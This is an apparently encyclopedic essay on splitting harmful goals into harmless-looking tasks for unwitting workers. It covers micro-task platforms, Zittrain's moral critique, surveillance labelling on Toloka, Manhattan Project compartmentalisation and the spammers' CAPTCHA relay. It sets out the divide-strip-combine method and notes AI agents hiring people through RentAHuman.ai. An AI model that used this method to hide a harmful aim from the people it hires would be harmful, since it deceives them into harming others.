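# Splitting a harmful goal into innocent tasks for people who do not know the purpose

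## Micro-tasks, games with a purpose and workers who do not know the aim

Splitting a harmful goal into innocent tasks is a way to get help from people who would refuse if they knew the goal. The initiator, who pursues the overall goal and hands out the work, divides it into sub-tasks that each look harmless and gives each one to a different person. These unwitting workers do their part without knowing the goal it serves, sometimes for pay and sometimes because the task is presented as a game.

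Suppose a burglar wants to know when a certain house is empty. He pays one stranger ten dollars to photograph the street, as if for a property listing. He pays another to note which parking spaces are free at nine each morning, and a third to deliver leaflets and report which doors opened. These errands are all lawful and ordinary paid work. The three strangers have never met, and only the burglar knows what their answers add up to. Giving each participant only the information needed for one part is called compartmentalisation, and armies and intelligence services also practise it on their own staff. The burglar then joins the answers in what is called the combination step. Before that step, there is no plan for anyone else to see.

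### Micro-task platforms and human computation

Micro-task platforms, websites where people do small jobs for small sums, removed most of the effort of finding willing strangers. The best known was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in late 2005. Employers, called "requesters", posted jobs such as surveys, transcription and content moderation, and approved workers chose from the list. More than 500,000 people once had accounts, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker's account of the platform. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the site on 30 September. By then, other companies, including Toloka and Appen, had built businesses on similar labour.

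A field of computer science called human computation grew up around the same practice. Quinn and Bederson (2011), in *Human Computation*, trace the term's modern use to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis on using human brains to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve. From later usage they draw two conditions. The problem must be one that a computer might someday handle, and the system must direct the participants. Wikipedia falls outside the definition because its contributors decide for themselves which articles to write. The second condition is important for concealment because people who only answer the question on the screen don't need to know what the project is, as they would if they were choosing what to contribute.

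Most of these systems gather small units of work from many people and combine them into an answer. Many also split a single request, such as the pages of a book or the frames of a video, into separate tasks. In *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013) compare a worker on Mechanical Turk to one processor in a distributed computing system, where a programmer divides a computation among machines. They hoped the comparison would lead to more skilled and better paid work, but also noted that crowds can serve questionable goals, potentially including the search for dissidents. Most crowd work at the time consisted of small, uniform, independent tasks. Kittur and colleagues thought anything more complicated was hard to divide, and it is no easier to divide for someone with a bad purpose.

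In a game with a purpose, people do the same kind of work without wages because they enjoy the game. They have to perform a useful computation to score points. In the ESP Game, the standard example, pairs of strangers label images by trying to think of the same word. Quinn and Bederson caution that it is difficult to turn a computational task into a fun game, so an initiator cannot easily use this method for every sub-task.

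### Zittrain's argument about moral choice

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised an early moral objection to micro-task work in *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008). Zittrain observes that cheap networks let an employer separate nearly any mental task from its project and send it to whoever is free. The people who do these tasks may change employers by the minute, and they gain no sense of the larger enterprise. By contrast, someone offered a job at a tobacco company can weigh whether to take it, and even a conscript, who has no choice, can see signs of how the work affects the world. One task on Mechanical Turk in 2008 was to highlight the pavement at bus stops in pictures of city streets. Workers could not tell from the task who wanted the pavement marked, or why, so they lost the chance to judge whether the work did good or harm, which Zittrain calls its "moral valence".

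Zittrain objects to the loss of freedom as much as to the results. He counts this loss among what he calls "dignitary harms", so on his view the worker loses something even if the pictures only ever helped a bus company. He grants that factory workers have long been cut off from the meaning of what they make, but adds that online workers are also cut off from each other, so they cannot easily discuss the work with the person doing the next piece.

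Zittrain separates paid tasks from "epiphenomenal" work, which somebody gleans as a by-product of what people do for other reasons. A paid worker knows that there is an employer, and can ask questions or turn the job down. A person who is playing a game or passing a website's are-you-human test may not realise that there is any work to refuse. Zittrain contrasts this person with a defence lawyer, who may have to help a guilty client but chose the profession and can point to the role of loyalty to clients in the legal system. The essay's one real example of a harmful purpose involved unpaid work of this kind. Spammers had visitors to free pornography pages solve puzzles copied from the sites that the spammers wanted to get into.

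The larger dangers were still hypothetical. In *Work the new digital sweatshops*, a Newsweek article, Zittrain (2009) suggested that Iran's leaders could ask Mechanical Turk workers to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens, for about $17,000 per protester. (At a penny a task, that sum buys 1.7 million tasks, so each would have to cover about 42 faces.) He also considered skilled workers, such as a chemist who might synthesise a new compound for a stranger and never learn that it was used as a poison.

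Something close to the Iranian example has since happened in Moscow. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) traced tasks on Toloka to NTechLab and Tevian, which supply face-recognition software to the city's surveillance system. The European Union had sanctioned both companies in 2023 for their part in the detention of protesters. Workers drew boxes around human bodies, described what people in short clips were doing, or sent in pictures of their own faces, in one case for fifty cents per five pictures. Zittrain had imagined workers identifying protesters directly, whereas the Toloka workers helped train the kind of software that identifies them. This put them a step further from any arrest and made the purpose harder to guess.

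The law professor Eric Goldman accepted only part of the argument. His *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing* (2009), a reply to a talk in which Zittrain made it, points out that most economic transactions involve undisclosed private benefits and that normally nobody worries about them. If people enjoy a game, it is not clear that they would choose better, or have more fun, if they knew that its owner also gets useful labels. But Goldman thought Zittrain's argument was strongest on repressive governments and spammers who farm out harmful work to people who do not know it is harmful. That seems the right place to draw the line, because undisclosed purposes are common and become a serious wrong to workers when those workers would have refused had they known.

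### Division of labour and conspiracy

The same distinction separates the practice from ordinary division of labour. Few people who make a component see the finished product, and a firm may keep quiet about its customer for fear of competitors, or because nobody asked. Someone who splits up a harmful goal hides the aim because workers would object to it. A rough test is whether workers would carry on if they knew the aim. Most image labellers will carry on if a carmaker explains that their boxes will help a car detect pedestrians, but the burglar cannot explain the aim without risking a refusal.

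According to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), another investigation by the Bureau, the Australian company Appen won US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, and told none of its gig workers that they might be working for the American armed forces. Some of those workers came from countries that US forces had attacked. Some people would have refused the work and others would not have minded, but the industry routinely keeps workers in the dark about purpose, so the silence does not prove that Appen expected anyone to refuse. Cases like this show what a worker can and cannot see, whether the secrecy protects a contract or prevents objections, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate deception.

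Conspiracy also differs in that conspirators have agreed on a criminal aim, while unwitting workers have agreed only to an errand, often without knowing that other workers exist. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) sketches a scheme in which one worker creates verified accounts and another uses them to represent an invented person in professional settings. The two need never meet or hear of each other. The second worker could hardly think the job innocent, though, so whether workers remain unwitting depends on how the scheme is divided. An unwitting worker who goes to the police can describe only the errand, whereas a conspirator could reveal the whole plan. In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone whom another person uses to commit a crime and who lacks the guilty knowledge or capacity to be convicted of it.

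The initiator may be a single person, like the burglar, a company, like NTechLab, or a state. States usually buy through contractors, so even the people who hand out the tasks may know only part of the purpose. Nine former Appen managers told the Bureau that the company closely guarded the specifics of its military projects.

An AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, can also fill this role. By 2011 programs could already post tasks on Mechanical Turk automatically, but a person had written each program for a particular job. In February 2026 a marketplace called RentAHuman.ai opened so that AI agents could hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 job postings there and found that 99 had come through channels built for software, though a person may have directed the software in any of these cases. The site's data listed the poster as "human" for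 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent had hired them.

### Four states of knowledge

Workers can be ignorant in different ways, and the differences affect both how they behave and how far anyone can blame them.

A *fully unwitting* worker has no idea what the goal is and sees no reason to wonder. The Toloka workers came close to this. They heard little about the purpose of their tasks, and although they could often see which company had ordered them, that would not help a worker who had never heard of the company. One worker in India, whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism calls Santosh, was concerned to learn that his tasks for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance.

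Other workers have been *told a false purpose*, which answers any questions they may have had about the aim of the work. In a 2011 review of Zittrain's essay for the site Jotwell, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale imagined young people short of money who believe they are combing through browsing data to find fellow environmentalists, when they are really compiling a mailing list of voters whom a campaign advertisement might sway. A cover story like this can attract people who would be put off if they were told nothing. It also carries a risk for the initiator, because a witness can later repeat the lie.

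A worker who is *suspicious but not asking* has noticed that something is odd but does not ask about it. If the worker deliberately avoids asking, lawyers call it wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as knowledge. It is easy to confuse with asking and getting no answer, which is what happened to two men who worked for Appen. One, whom the Pulitzer Center article calls Ismail, transcribed Somali recordings, work he began while living in a Kenyan refugee camp. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for but never settled on an answer, and the platform concealed even the project manager's name. The Bureau could not establish whether his recordings ever reached a military customer. The other, a former employee who ran teams of Somali workers, felt on one occasion that he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

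A *knowing* worker understands the goal and does the job anyway. An initiator may still end up with some knowing workers because, as Goldman remarked, some people need cash so desperately that they will take it whatever the work is for. Knowledge can also be partial. One advertisement on RentAHuman.ai offered sixty dollars an hour to sit job interviews under another person's profile. Whoever took that job would know that it deceived an employer but might not know why.

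Workers who start out unsuspecting can later come to doubt a task's purpose. In *Done Data Work?* (2026), Kauffman describes this happening to her on Mechanical Turk. From late 2016 she marked whales, nesting cranes and Galápagos tortoises on aerial and satellite images for a requester named GeoHIVE. She had studied geology, looked forward to the tasks and saw no reason to look the company up. Several years later, GeoHIVE asked her to mark border crossings, with examples that showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. She tried to believe that the labels would help people who needed food or water. After a few tasks, which paid 25 to 65 cents a set, she stopped, and she and other workers began to look into the requester. It belonged to Maxar, a company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. She writes that she would not knowingly have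 worked for either department. She never learned what the border images were for.

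## How a goal is split into parts that look harmless

Kauffman worked for GeoHIVE for years without suspicion because marking a nest is much like marking a footpath, and neither task requires the worker to know who wants the marks. To get this kind of help, an initiator divides the goal, removes the context from each part, assigns the parts, collects and checks the results, and combines them. Employers of honest crowd workers go through the same five stages, usually to save money.

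### From one goal to many tasks

The computer scientist James Caverlee (2013), in *Exploitation in Human Computation Systems*, imagines workers who believe they are tracking elephants for conservation while poachers use the data. Suppose the poachers have hours of film from cameras in a nature reserve. They divide the problem of predicting where the elephants will be into questions a stranger can answer in seconds, such as how many elephants are in a single frame. This works because each frame can be answered independently. When parts depend on each other, a worker on one part has to see some of the others and begins to see the plan.

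Removing the context often takes no extra effort. Someone who sees a few frames from a handful of videos may have no idea of the overall goal, and Caverlee notes that in many settings nobody objects to this. Some companies remove context to protect their clients. Stanford FSI's *Jonathan Zittrain on minds for sale*, a summary of one of Zittrain's talks, reports that the firm Microtask cut scanned documents into two-second tasks so that a crowd could process sensitive material. Splitting the work rarely hides everything. Cryptographers have a strict version called secret sharing, in which a single piece reveals nothing, but a picture of an elephant at a waterhole always reveals something. The poachers therefore add a false context, the conservation project, to explain what the workers see.

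How the poachers assign the frames determines how much any one worker could work out. A person will learn the herd's habits from labeling every frame from one waterhole, but not from labeling frames from all over the reserve. Scattering the work is less efficient, since each new worker needs instructions and few stay long enough to become good at it.

The poachers then collect the answers and look for bad ones. They combine the rest with a map of the camera locations, which they never gave to the workers. Without the map, the labels are only counts of elephants. When an initiator can hold back a piece like this, workers could not reconstruct the plan even if they compared all their answers.

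### Pools, chains and meetings

The elephant counts are *pooled results*, meaning that each worker answers separately and the initiator adds the answers together in any order. Pools can be very large and quick to form. *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009) reports that in December 2009 a team of 5,000 people, assembled in two hours, found ten weather balloons that the Pentagon's research agency had hidden across the United States. A pool still works if a few workers drop out, but it is vulnerable to false answers. Caverlee notes that some people in the balloon contest deliberately reported balloons that were not there.

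In a *chain*, one worker's result is the next worker's starting point. *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir of his work on the atomic bomb, describes a room of women with mechanical calculators who tested a long calculation before the IBM machines for it arrived. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and a third cubed the number on each index card and passed it on. They worked much faster this way than when each person did every step, and matched the predicted speed of the machines until they got tired. None of them needed to know what the numbers meant. Errors also pass down a chain. When the machines took over, Feynman's group found one wrong card spoiled its neighbours in the next cycle and more cards in the cycle after that.

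Other plans depend on *parts that meet at one place or time*. Caverlee cites criminals who broke into a card-processing company in 2013, raised the withdrawal limits on some cash cards and sent the cards to dozens of people around the world, who withdrew $45 million at the same time. The case illustrates timing rather than unwitting work, since people who empty cash machines with somebody else's card can hardly think the job innocent. Timing matters because a bank that noticed the first withdrawals could have blocked the rest. It also makes these plans easier to disrupt than plans that pool answers, because an initiator can replace a missing answer the next day but not a person who fails to turn up at the agreed minute.

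### Searching 72 million faces

Zittrain's example of the Iranian protesters is a pooled plan, and its cost depends heavily on how the initiator designs the task. The price of $17,000 per protester comes to about 0.024 cents per citizen, so each one-cent task contains 42 faces.

The task in Campbell's account of the scheme is much smaller. A worker sees a photograph from a protest beside five pictures drawn at random from the country's identity-card records, and reports whether any of them match. At five pictures per task, a full search takes 14.4 million tasks and costs $144,000 at one cent each. Campbell mentions "a few cents", and at three cents the total would be $432,000.

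Sorting the pictures first would lower the cost. The Harvard blog post *Is government use of UbiComp ethical?* describes a version in which workers sort the identity photographs by gender and age range before anybody matches faces. If the sorting produced eight groups of equal size, a protester whose group was known would have to be compared with only 9 million people. That would take 1.8 million five-face tasks and cost $18,000, close to Zittrain's figure. Sorting everybody would cost another $144,000 at the same rate, but only once, however many protesters the government wanted to find. A government might not have to pay even that, since identity records commonly include sex and date of birth.

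These prices assume that workers make no mistakes. If they wrongly report a match for one face in a thousand, a search of 72 million faces produces 72,000 false matches. A second group of workers could check those, five per task, for $144. Missed matches are much more expensive to correct, because the government cannot tell which "no" answers are wrong and would have to repeat the whole search.

*Life in a clickshop* (Elisabeth Oppenheimer, 2010) describes how a group called the Extraordinaries reversed Zittrain's example of workers matching faces to identify dissidents. After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, the group had volunteers compare news photographs from Haiti with pictures of people whose relatives were looking for them. The task looks the same on the screen whether the person sought is missing or a dissident, so a worker could not have guessed the purpose from the pictures.

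In Iran, supporters of the government did not hide their aim of identifying protesters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran Uses Internet as a Tool Against Protesters* (2010) reported that a site loyal to President Ahmadinejad had published 47 pictures from the December demonstrations, with about 100 faces circled in red, in the hope that informants would name them. Informants who supported the government did not need to be deceived about this aim, and an acquaintance can recognise a face without searching any records.

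Software now does this kind of matching, as it does for Moscow's surveillance system. In a later post on the blog that carried Oppenheimer's piece, Zittrain wrote that a developer could collect photographs from social media and use a trained program to identify people. The protester example is therefore out of date, since the job no longer needs micro-task workers. The method still applies to jobs that need a person, such as one where somebody has to stand in a particular street.

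### *The Naked Sun* and the word "knowingly"

A worker in Zittrain's example could sincerely promise never to knowingly help a repressive government, and still do the task. Isaac Asimov built a detective novel, *The Naked Sun* (1957), around this loophole. Its robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. According to the plot summary in Fandom's *The Naked Sun*, the roboticist Jothan Leebig realises that the law is missing the word "knowingly". A robot will refuse to do harm only if it knows that harm will follow.

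Leebig uses two robots to poison an investigator. In outline, one robot adds a substance to a drink without knowing that anyone will drink it, and another serves the drink without knowing what is in it. Together the two acts poison the man, though neither would do so alone. If the law forbids only acts that a robot knows will cause harm, it forbids neither of these.

Giving the robots more information would help, as would a rule that binds the person who gives the orders. Making the robots more obedient would not help, since they already obey the law perfectly. Leebig is human, so the Three Laws do not apply to him, and only he knows about both acts. The novel's detective, Elijah Baley, points out that somebody could extend the method to make robots fight wars.

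Asimov could decide what each robot knew, and his robots had no reason to wonder about an odd instruction. Anyone who splits a harmful goal among people has to keep them ignorant of the purpose while they talk to each other, read newspapers and look at what is in front of them.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-documented large attempt to split a goal this way is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that employed tens of thousands of people to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The project's regulations allowed people only the classified information they needed for their jobs. Wherever possible, employees worked in small teams that could not inspect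 or discuss other teams' work.

The Army applied the same principle to blueprints and purchases. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person would learn much from them. It barred equipment makers from making and assembling an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could easily tell what the materials were for.

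#### What the workers knew

Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and most did not know exactly what their building produced. About 10,000 young women operated the controls of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Accounts differ on what they were told. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* says administrators gave them no clue, while the Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) says they were told only that the work was vital to the war effort. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials gave employees at this plant a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. These accounts may describe different groups of workers or different times.

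Whatever they heard, many of the women did not know what their work was for. Gladys Owens, one of the operators, came back to Oak Ridge in 2004 and told the plant's historian, Ray Smith, "I never did know what I was doing". A worker who did calculations at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew a little more. In an oral history published by the Nuclear Museum, this worker remembers knowing that the mathematics was connected with the war and might end it quickly, and asking no questions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that many employees discovered what they had been making when they heard the news of Hiroshima on the radio.

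#### What outsiders guessed

People who lived near Los Alamos could see that something large was going on. John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, heard their theories while on holiday and published them in March 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein reprints the article in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013). Thousands of people supposedly believed that the laboratory was developing chemical weapons. Others thought it made explosives, which was nearly right, and some had heard of a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. Raper also passed on gossip that each mechanic there took a piece of work only to a certain point, then handed it to the next. The gossip exaggerated the real policy of dividing up the work, but Wellerstein points out that it gave a spy a clue to how important the place was.

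Feynman tells a similar story on a smaller scale. His group at Princeton was told not to buy train tickets at the local station, because so many people going to Albuquerque would look suspicious. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else bought theirs elsewhere, he could safely buy his there. When he did, the clerk replied, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" The group had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque through the station for weeks.

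#### What leaked

The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leaks of information to unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Some turned out to be harmless. In 1943, for example, investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons had mentioned the energy in uranium 235, and traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

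Soviet spies did far more damage, above all at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, passed on secrets. The project's own agents learned of the spying there only after the war. By 1945, politicians and journalists in Washington knew that the Army was working on an atomic weapon, which Wellerstein calls an "open secret" in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013). Groves had wanted to keep Congress out, but by early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming financial year, so officials had to brief the leaders of both parties. A year later Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of waste, refused to approve the next request without more information. He and four colleagues eventually toured the Oak Ridge site.

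The Manhattan Project hid its goal from most workers for years, but not from a determined foreign power. The Army also had two advantages that a private initiator hiding a crime lacks. It could censor mail and post guards, and several of the women at Oak Ridge remembered co-workers who had asked too many questions and then disappeared from their jobs. It could also appeal to patriotism, which the official history names among the main reasons people kept quiet. Workers generally knew that they were helping to fight a war, and many would presumably have agreed to help if they had known how their work contributed.

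Some workers had mixed feelings when they found out. Ruth Huddleston, another of the operators, was at work when she heard about Hiroshima. She told an interviewer that her first thought was that her boyfriend would be coming home. Then she heard how many people had died and realised she had played a part in it. "I still don't like the idea, you know," she said, though she also thought somebody had to do it.

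### Where splitting breaks down

Some parts of a plan cannot be made to look innocent. An initiator can easily disguise a request to count cars, but not a request to attend a job interview under a false name. Skilled work is often harder to disguise than simple work, because someone who knows enough to do it may also recognise its purpose. Zittrain's chemist, for instance, might well ask why a stranger wants a poisonous compound.

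The last step is often openly harmful. In the burglary example, strangers can photograph the street and watch the parking spaces, but somebody still has to break into the house. The Iranian police would have to know that they were arresting a protester. In *The Naked Sun*, the last step is only to serve a drink, because the first robot has already unknowingly poisoned it. An initiator who cannot arrange something similar has to take the last step in person or find a knowing accomplice, who can reveal the plan.

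#### Errors that workers cannot see

Workers without context also make mistakes that they cannot notice. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the Oak Ridge plant because its staff kept measuring the uranium incorrectly, despite instructions from Los Alamos. He found them preparing to handle the purified material in a way that could have set off a deadly nuclear reaction. They did not know this was dangerous. The Army had considered the risk and dismissed it because its planners did not know a fact that was common knowledge among physicists at Los Alamos.

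Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain what had to change, and a colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood how the reaction worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Once the engineers had the explanation, they began to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

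Feynman also saw a gain in speed when he took over the group that ran the IBM machines at Los Alamos. The Army had chosen its members for their engineering ability and told them nothing, and they had solved three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to explain to them in a lecture what the numbers were for. They began to work at night without supervision and invented better methods, and they solved nine problems in the next three months. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise reports that the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks.

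The lecture probably does not explain all of this ninefold increase. The group got a new manager at about the same time, because the previous supervisor had been neglecting it. It also started using coloured cards to run two or three problems at once. But some of the improvements do seem to have depended on understanding. When a wrong card turned up during an urgent calculation, the group came up with a fix that people told only to punch holes could hardly have invented. The group worked out how far the error could have spread and reran only about ten cards around it, while the full deck of fifty carried on.

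The women at the Oak Ridge controls are a counterexample. They knew less about the process than the scientists did but got better results. According to the National Park Service, this was because the scientists overthought their adjustments and tried to fix faults themselves, whereas the women called a supervisor. It probably also helped that an operator's job was to turn knobs to keep the output high, so she could tell whether she was doing well without knowing what the output was. That is harder in a long calculation, where a wrong number looks like a right one. Splitting should therefore harm the quality of work least when each part has its own visible measure of success and someone better informed is available to deal with problems.

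Groves believed that compartmentalisation made the project more efficient because people kept to their own work. Many of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the policy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put "two and two together" when the relevant information was in different compartments. Nobody can test his figure, and he had opposed the policy while working on the project. James Franck, another physicist, conceded that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

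#### The cost of checking

An initiator who cannot rely on workers to spot mistakes needs other checks. Caverlee describes several that honest requesters use. They can give the same task to several people and combine the answers, score each worker and discard the work of those who do badly, or include a question whose answer they already know. Having three people do every task triples the wage bill. Test questions work only where the initiator already knows some of the answers, and they do not help with an errand such as watching a house, where the only check may be to send somebody else to watch it too.

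Checking workers' answers can also put the secrecy at risk. A worker whose answer is rejected may ask why, and an honest explanation may reveal what the answer was for. The initiator can refuse to explain and accept poorer work, or make up a reason that fits the cover story. If all the parts of the plan come together at one moment, there may be no time to correct anything.

#### Somebody has to know the whole plan

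The person who divides the goal and combines the results has to understand how the parts fit together, however well the workers are separated. In the Manhattan Project this was Groves, described by the Nuclear Museum as the only person who knew about the entire project. Nobody could travel from one site to another without his permission.

Even so, Groves could not do all the combining himself. The bomb's designers had to solve problems that cut across many specialities, so J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could exchange ideas. Because the parts came together at the laboratory, a spy could learn the most there. Fuchs was one of the scientists who needed to understand the design, so he did not have to collect fragments from thousands of workers who did not know the purpose. An initiator who works alone has no colleague who could betray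 them in this way, but has to divide, check and combine all the work themselves, unless an AI agent can take over some of the planning.

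## Tasks disguised as games and puzzles

A game can hide a purpose more easily than a paid job, because players expect arbitrary instructions. Someone who gets ten dollars for photographing a statue may wonder who wants the picture and why it is worth ten dollars. A player who has to photograph the same statue in a treasure hunt will assume the task is part of the game.

In two extreme, invented examples, players collect keys that together open something real, or solve an online puzzle whose answer is a launch code. Both schemes would be much harder to carry out than they sound, for reasons that help explain which disguised tasks have worked in practice.

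### The key-collection game

A phone game could send players around a city to look for numbers called keys. Players score points by typing in the keys they find. When enough keys have come in, every screen shows that the city has won. The players don't know that the keys together make up the code to a company's safe, which the person running the game now has.

The company could have divided its code by secret sharing, so that no single director could open the safe alone. Suppose the code is the number 7. The company hides it in a straight line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. The code is the height of the line at x = 0, and the slope, 3, is a number that the company picked at random. Three directors each receive the height of the line at a different point. All the sums are modulo 11, which means counting round a clock whose eleven hours run from 0 to 10, so that 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. The shares are:

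- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Any two shares are enough to recover the code, because two points determine a line. Someone with the first two shares knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Moving from 10 to 2 on the eleven-hour clock takes three steps forward (to 0, then 1, then 2), so the slope is 3. Going back one step from f(1) means subtracting 3 from 10, which gives the code, 7.

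A director with only one share learns nothing about the code. The director who holds f(1) = 10 knows only that the code and the slope add up to 10 on the clock. The code could be 7 with a slope of 3, 8 with a slope of 2, or 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible codes fits exactly one slope, and since the company picked the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely. This would not work in ordinary arithmetic, where the second share would be 13. That is the code plus twice the slope, so its holder would know that the code was odd.

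Real codes are far longer, and a company that wants three directors present can use a parabola, which takes three points to fix, instead of a line. The spare share protects against loss, since any two of the three are enough to recover the code. It can also help detect mistakes. If somebody mistypes the first share as 9, then 9 and 2 produce a code of 5, which looks like any other code. Checking the third share would expose the mistake, because the line through 9 and 2 reaches 6 at x = 3 and the share is 5, but it would not show which of the three numbers was wrong.

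Secret sharing is much more useful to the company than to the person running the game. Whoever makes the shares must already know the code, so an initiator who could make them would not need players. The players in the example have to collect shares that the company made and gave to its directors. A player cannot tell what the number 10 opens from the number alone, but might be able to guess from where they found it. Copying a number from a poster in a park would not worry anyone, but directors keep their shares private, and a player whose next clue was on a card in a stranger's desk would have good reason to stop. Players also like to compare notes, and any two who did so in this example could work out the code, although they would not know what it was for.

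Most real sub-tasks, like the pictures of elephants at a waterhole, leak more than a share does even before anyone combines them.

### The launch-code puzzle

Someone who wanted a missile's eight-digit launch code could present the search for it as an online number puzzle, with a prize for the first person to find the right digits. Thousands of people might compete, and the winner would hand over the code without knowing what it was.

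A random launch code gives these players nothing to reason from, unlike a crossword, which has clues, or a sudoku, which has numbers already in the grid. Only someone who already knew the code could write clues that led to it, and that person would not need anyone to solve the puzzle.

The players could still guess the code. Eight digits allow 100 million codes, so 10,000 players who each tried one code a second would get through them all in 10,000 seconds, or just under two hours and 47 minutes, if the game gave each player a different set to try. If they all guessed at random, they would often repeat each other's guesses and would have only about a 63% chance of finding the right code in that time.

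It also assumes unlimited guesses. If a system allows them, the initiator does not need players, because a computer that tried a million codes a second would finish in 100 seconds. If the system locks after ten wrong codes, 10,000 players together get the same ten guesses as one player, out of 100 million possible codes. A crowd would not help even if a badly designed system showed which digits were correct, because one person could then find the code in at most 80 tries by testing ten values for each of the eight digits.

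Launch systems also require several authorised people to act, so a stranger with the right number could not launch anything. And the initiator would need access to the system before the game began, because the players' guesses would have to reach it.

The example is therefore a poor guide to how anyone might launch a missile, but it shows how little a player may know. Typing eight digits feels the same whether the digits complete a harmless puzzle or arm a weapon, and a more careful or intelligent player would be no better able to tell the difference from the screen.

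### The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA

Disguised puzzles work much better when the screen contains everything the player needs for the answer, as it did in the ESP Game, in which two players labelled the same image. If the picture shows a boy on a bicycle, one player might type "child" and the other "bike", and both keep typing until they enter the same word. They cannot talk to each other, so the easiest way to match is to describe the picture. Each player therefore checks the other's work without knowing it, whereas an employer would have to pay two people to label the same picture to get that check.

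Tens of thousands of people played, many of them for 40 hours a week, and according to Zittrain they produced more than 10 million labels within a few months. Each label required two matching answers, so at one cent per answer the labels would have cost at least $200,000. The players received only points, which they could not spend. *Is Your Mind for Sale?*, a Big Think article about one of Zittrain's later talks, gives his explanation that people crave positive feedback and the points supply it. Google licensed the game to improve its image search and closed its own version in 2011.

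The makers of the ESP Game said openly that players' descriptions of images would make searching easier and could help people with visual disabilities use the web, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Minds for Sale*. The labels did serve image search, which seems to have harmed no one. But players could not tell from the game alone that their labels had any use, and it would have worked just as well if its makers had said nothing or lied. Zittrain thought similar systems could be used to monitor borders, with questions such as how many people appear in a video and what they are doing.

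Luis von Ahn, who helped create the ESP Game, also built reCAPTCHA. It adapted the CAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors type distorted letters to prove they are human. In reCAPTCHA, the visitor saw two words. One had a known answer and served as the test. The other was a word that software had failed to read in a scanned text, and the visitor's answer helped to transcribe the text. The words appeared in random order, so visitors could not tell which was the test and had to try to read both.

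People who typed the words knew they were passing a test, but they could easily miss that they were also transcribing a book. The result was again harmless, but Zittrain argues that people solving such puzzles ought to know whether they are helping a university library, a religious institution, a political party or a spammer. When he wrote in 2008, no law dealt specifically with this kind of hidden work, but he suggested that American states could apply their general rules against unfair or deceptive trade practices. He also proposed letting people opt out, much as website owners can ask search engines not to harvest their links.

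These proposals would probably have the most effect on organisations with little to hide. A library loses almost nothing by telling visitors that they are helping to scan old books, but a spammer would lose many helpers by disclosing the purpose of their work, and so has a strong reason to ignore the rule.

### The CAPTCHA relay

The spammers in Zittrain's essay wanted to post comments on websites that used CAPTCHAs to block their programs, but they did not want to pay people to solve the tests. They offered free pornography, and by 2007 they were showing each visitor a CAPTCHA taken from one of those websites. When the visitor typed the answer, the spammer's computer received it and could enter it on the original site.

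This is the closest real counterpart to the launch-code puzzle. The visitors solved a puzzle for a reward, and their answer unlocked something that belonged to someone else. It worked because anyone can solve a CAPTCHA by looking at it, whereas no one can work out a random code that way. The test's designers had assumed that the person solving it would be the person seeking access, but the spammers got other people to solve it for them.

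The relay needed almost no cover story. Visitors knew they were solving a CAPTCHA and had seen many before, so they had good reason to think this one protected the page in front of them. They might have been suspicious if the site had asked them to write advertisements for strangers' blogs, but the spammers' own software did that part. The software also handled the combination step, which only required putting the right answer into the right box.

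This scheme did cause harm, but one solved CAPTCHA might let through only one unwanted comment, so spammers needed many visitors to solve them. In his 2009 talk, Zittrain described a version presented as a game, whose players unknowingly deciphered CAPTCHAs for spammers. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, he joked that it would be a strong candidate "if there was a Nobel Prize for pure evil". He seems to have meant the scheme's ingenuity more than its damage, since it made people defeat a test meant to protect them from spam.

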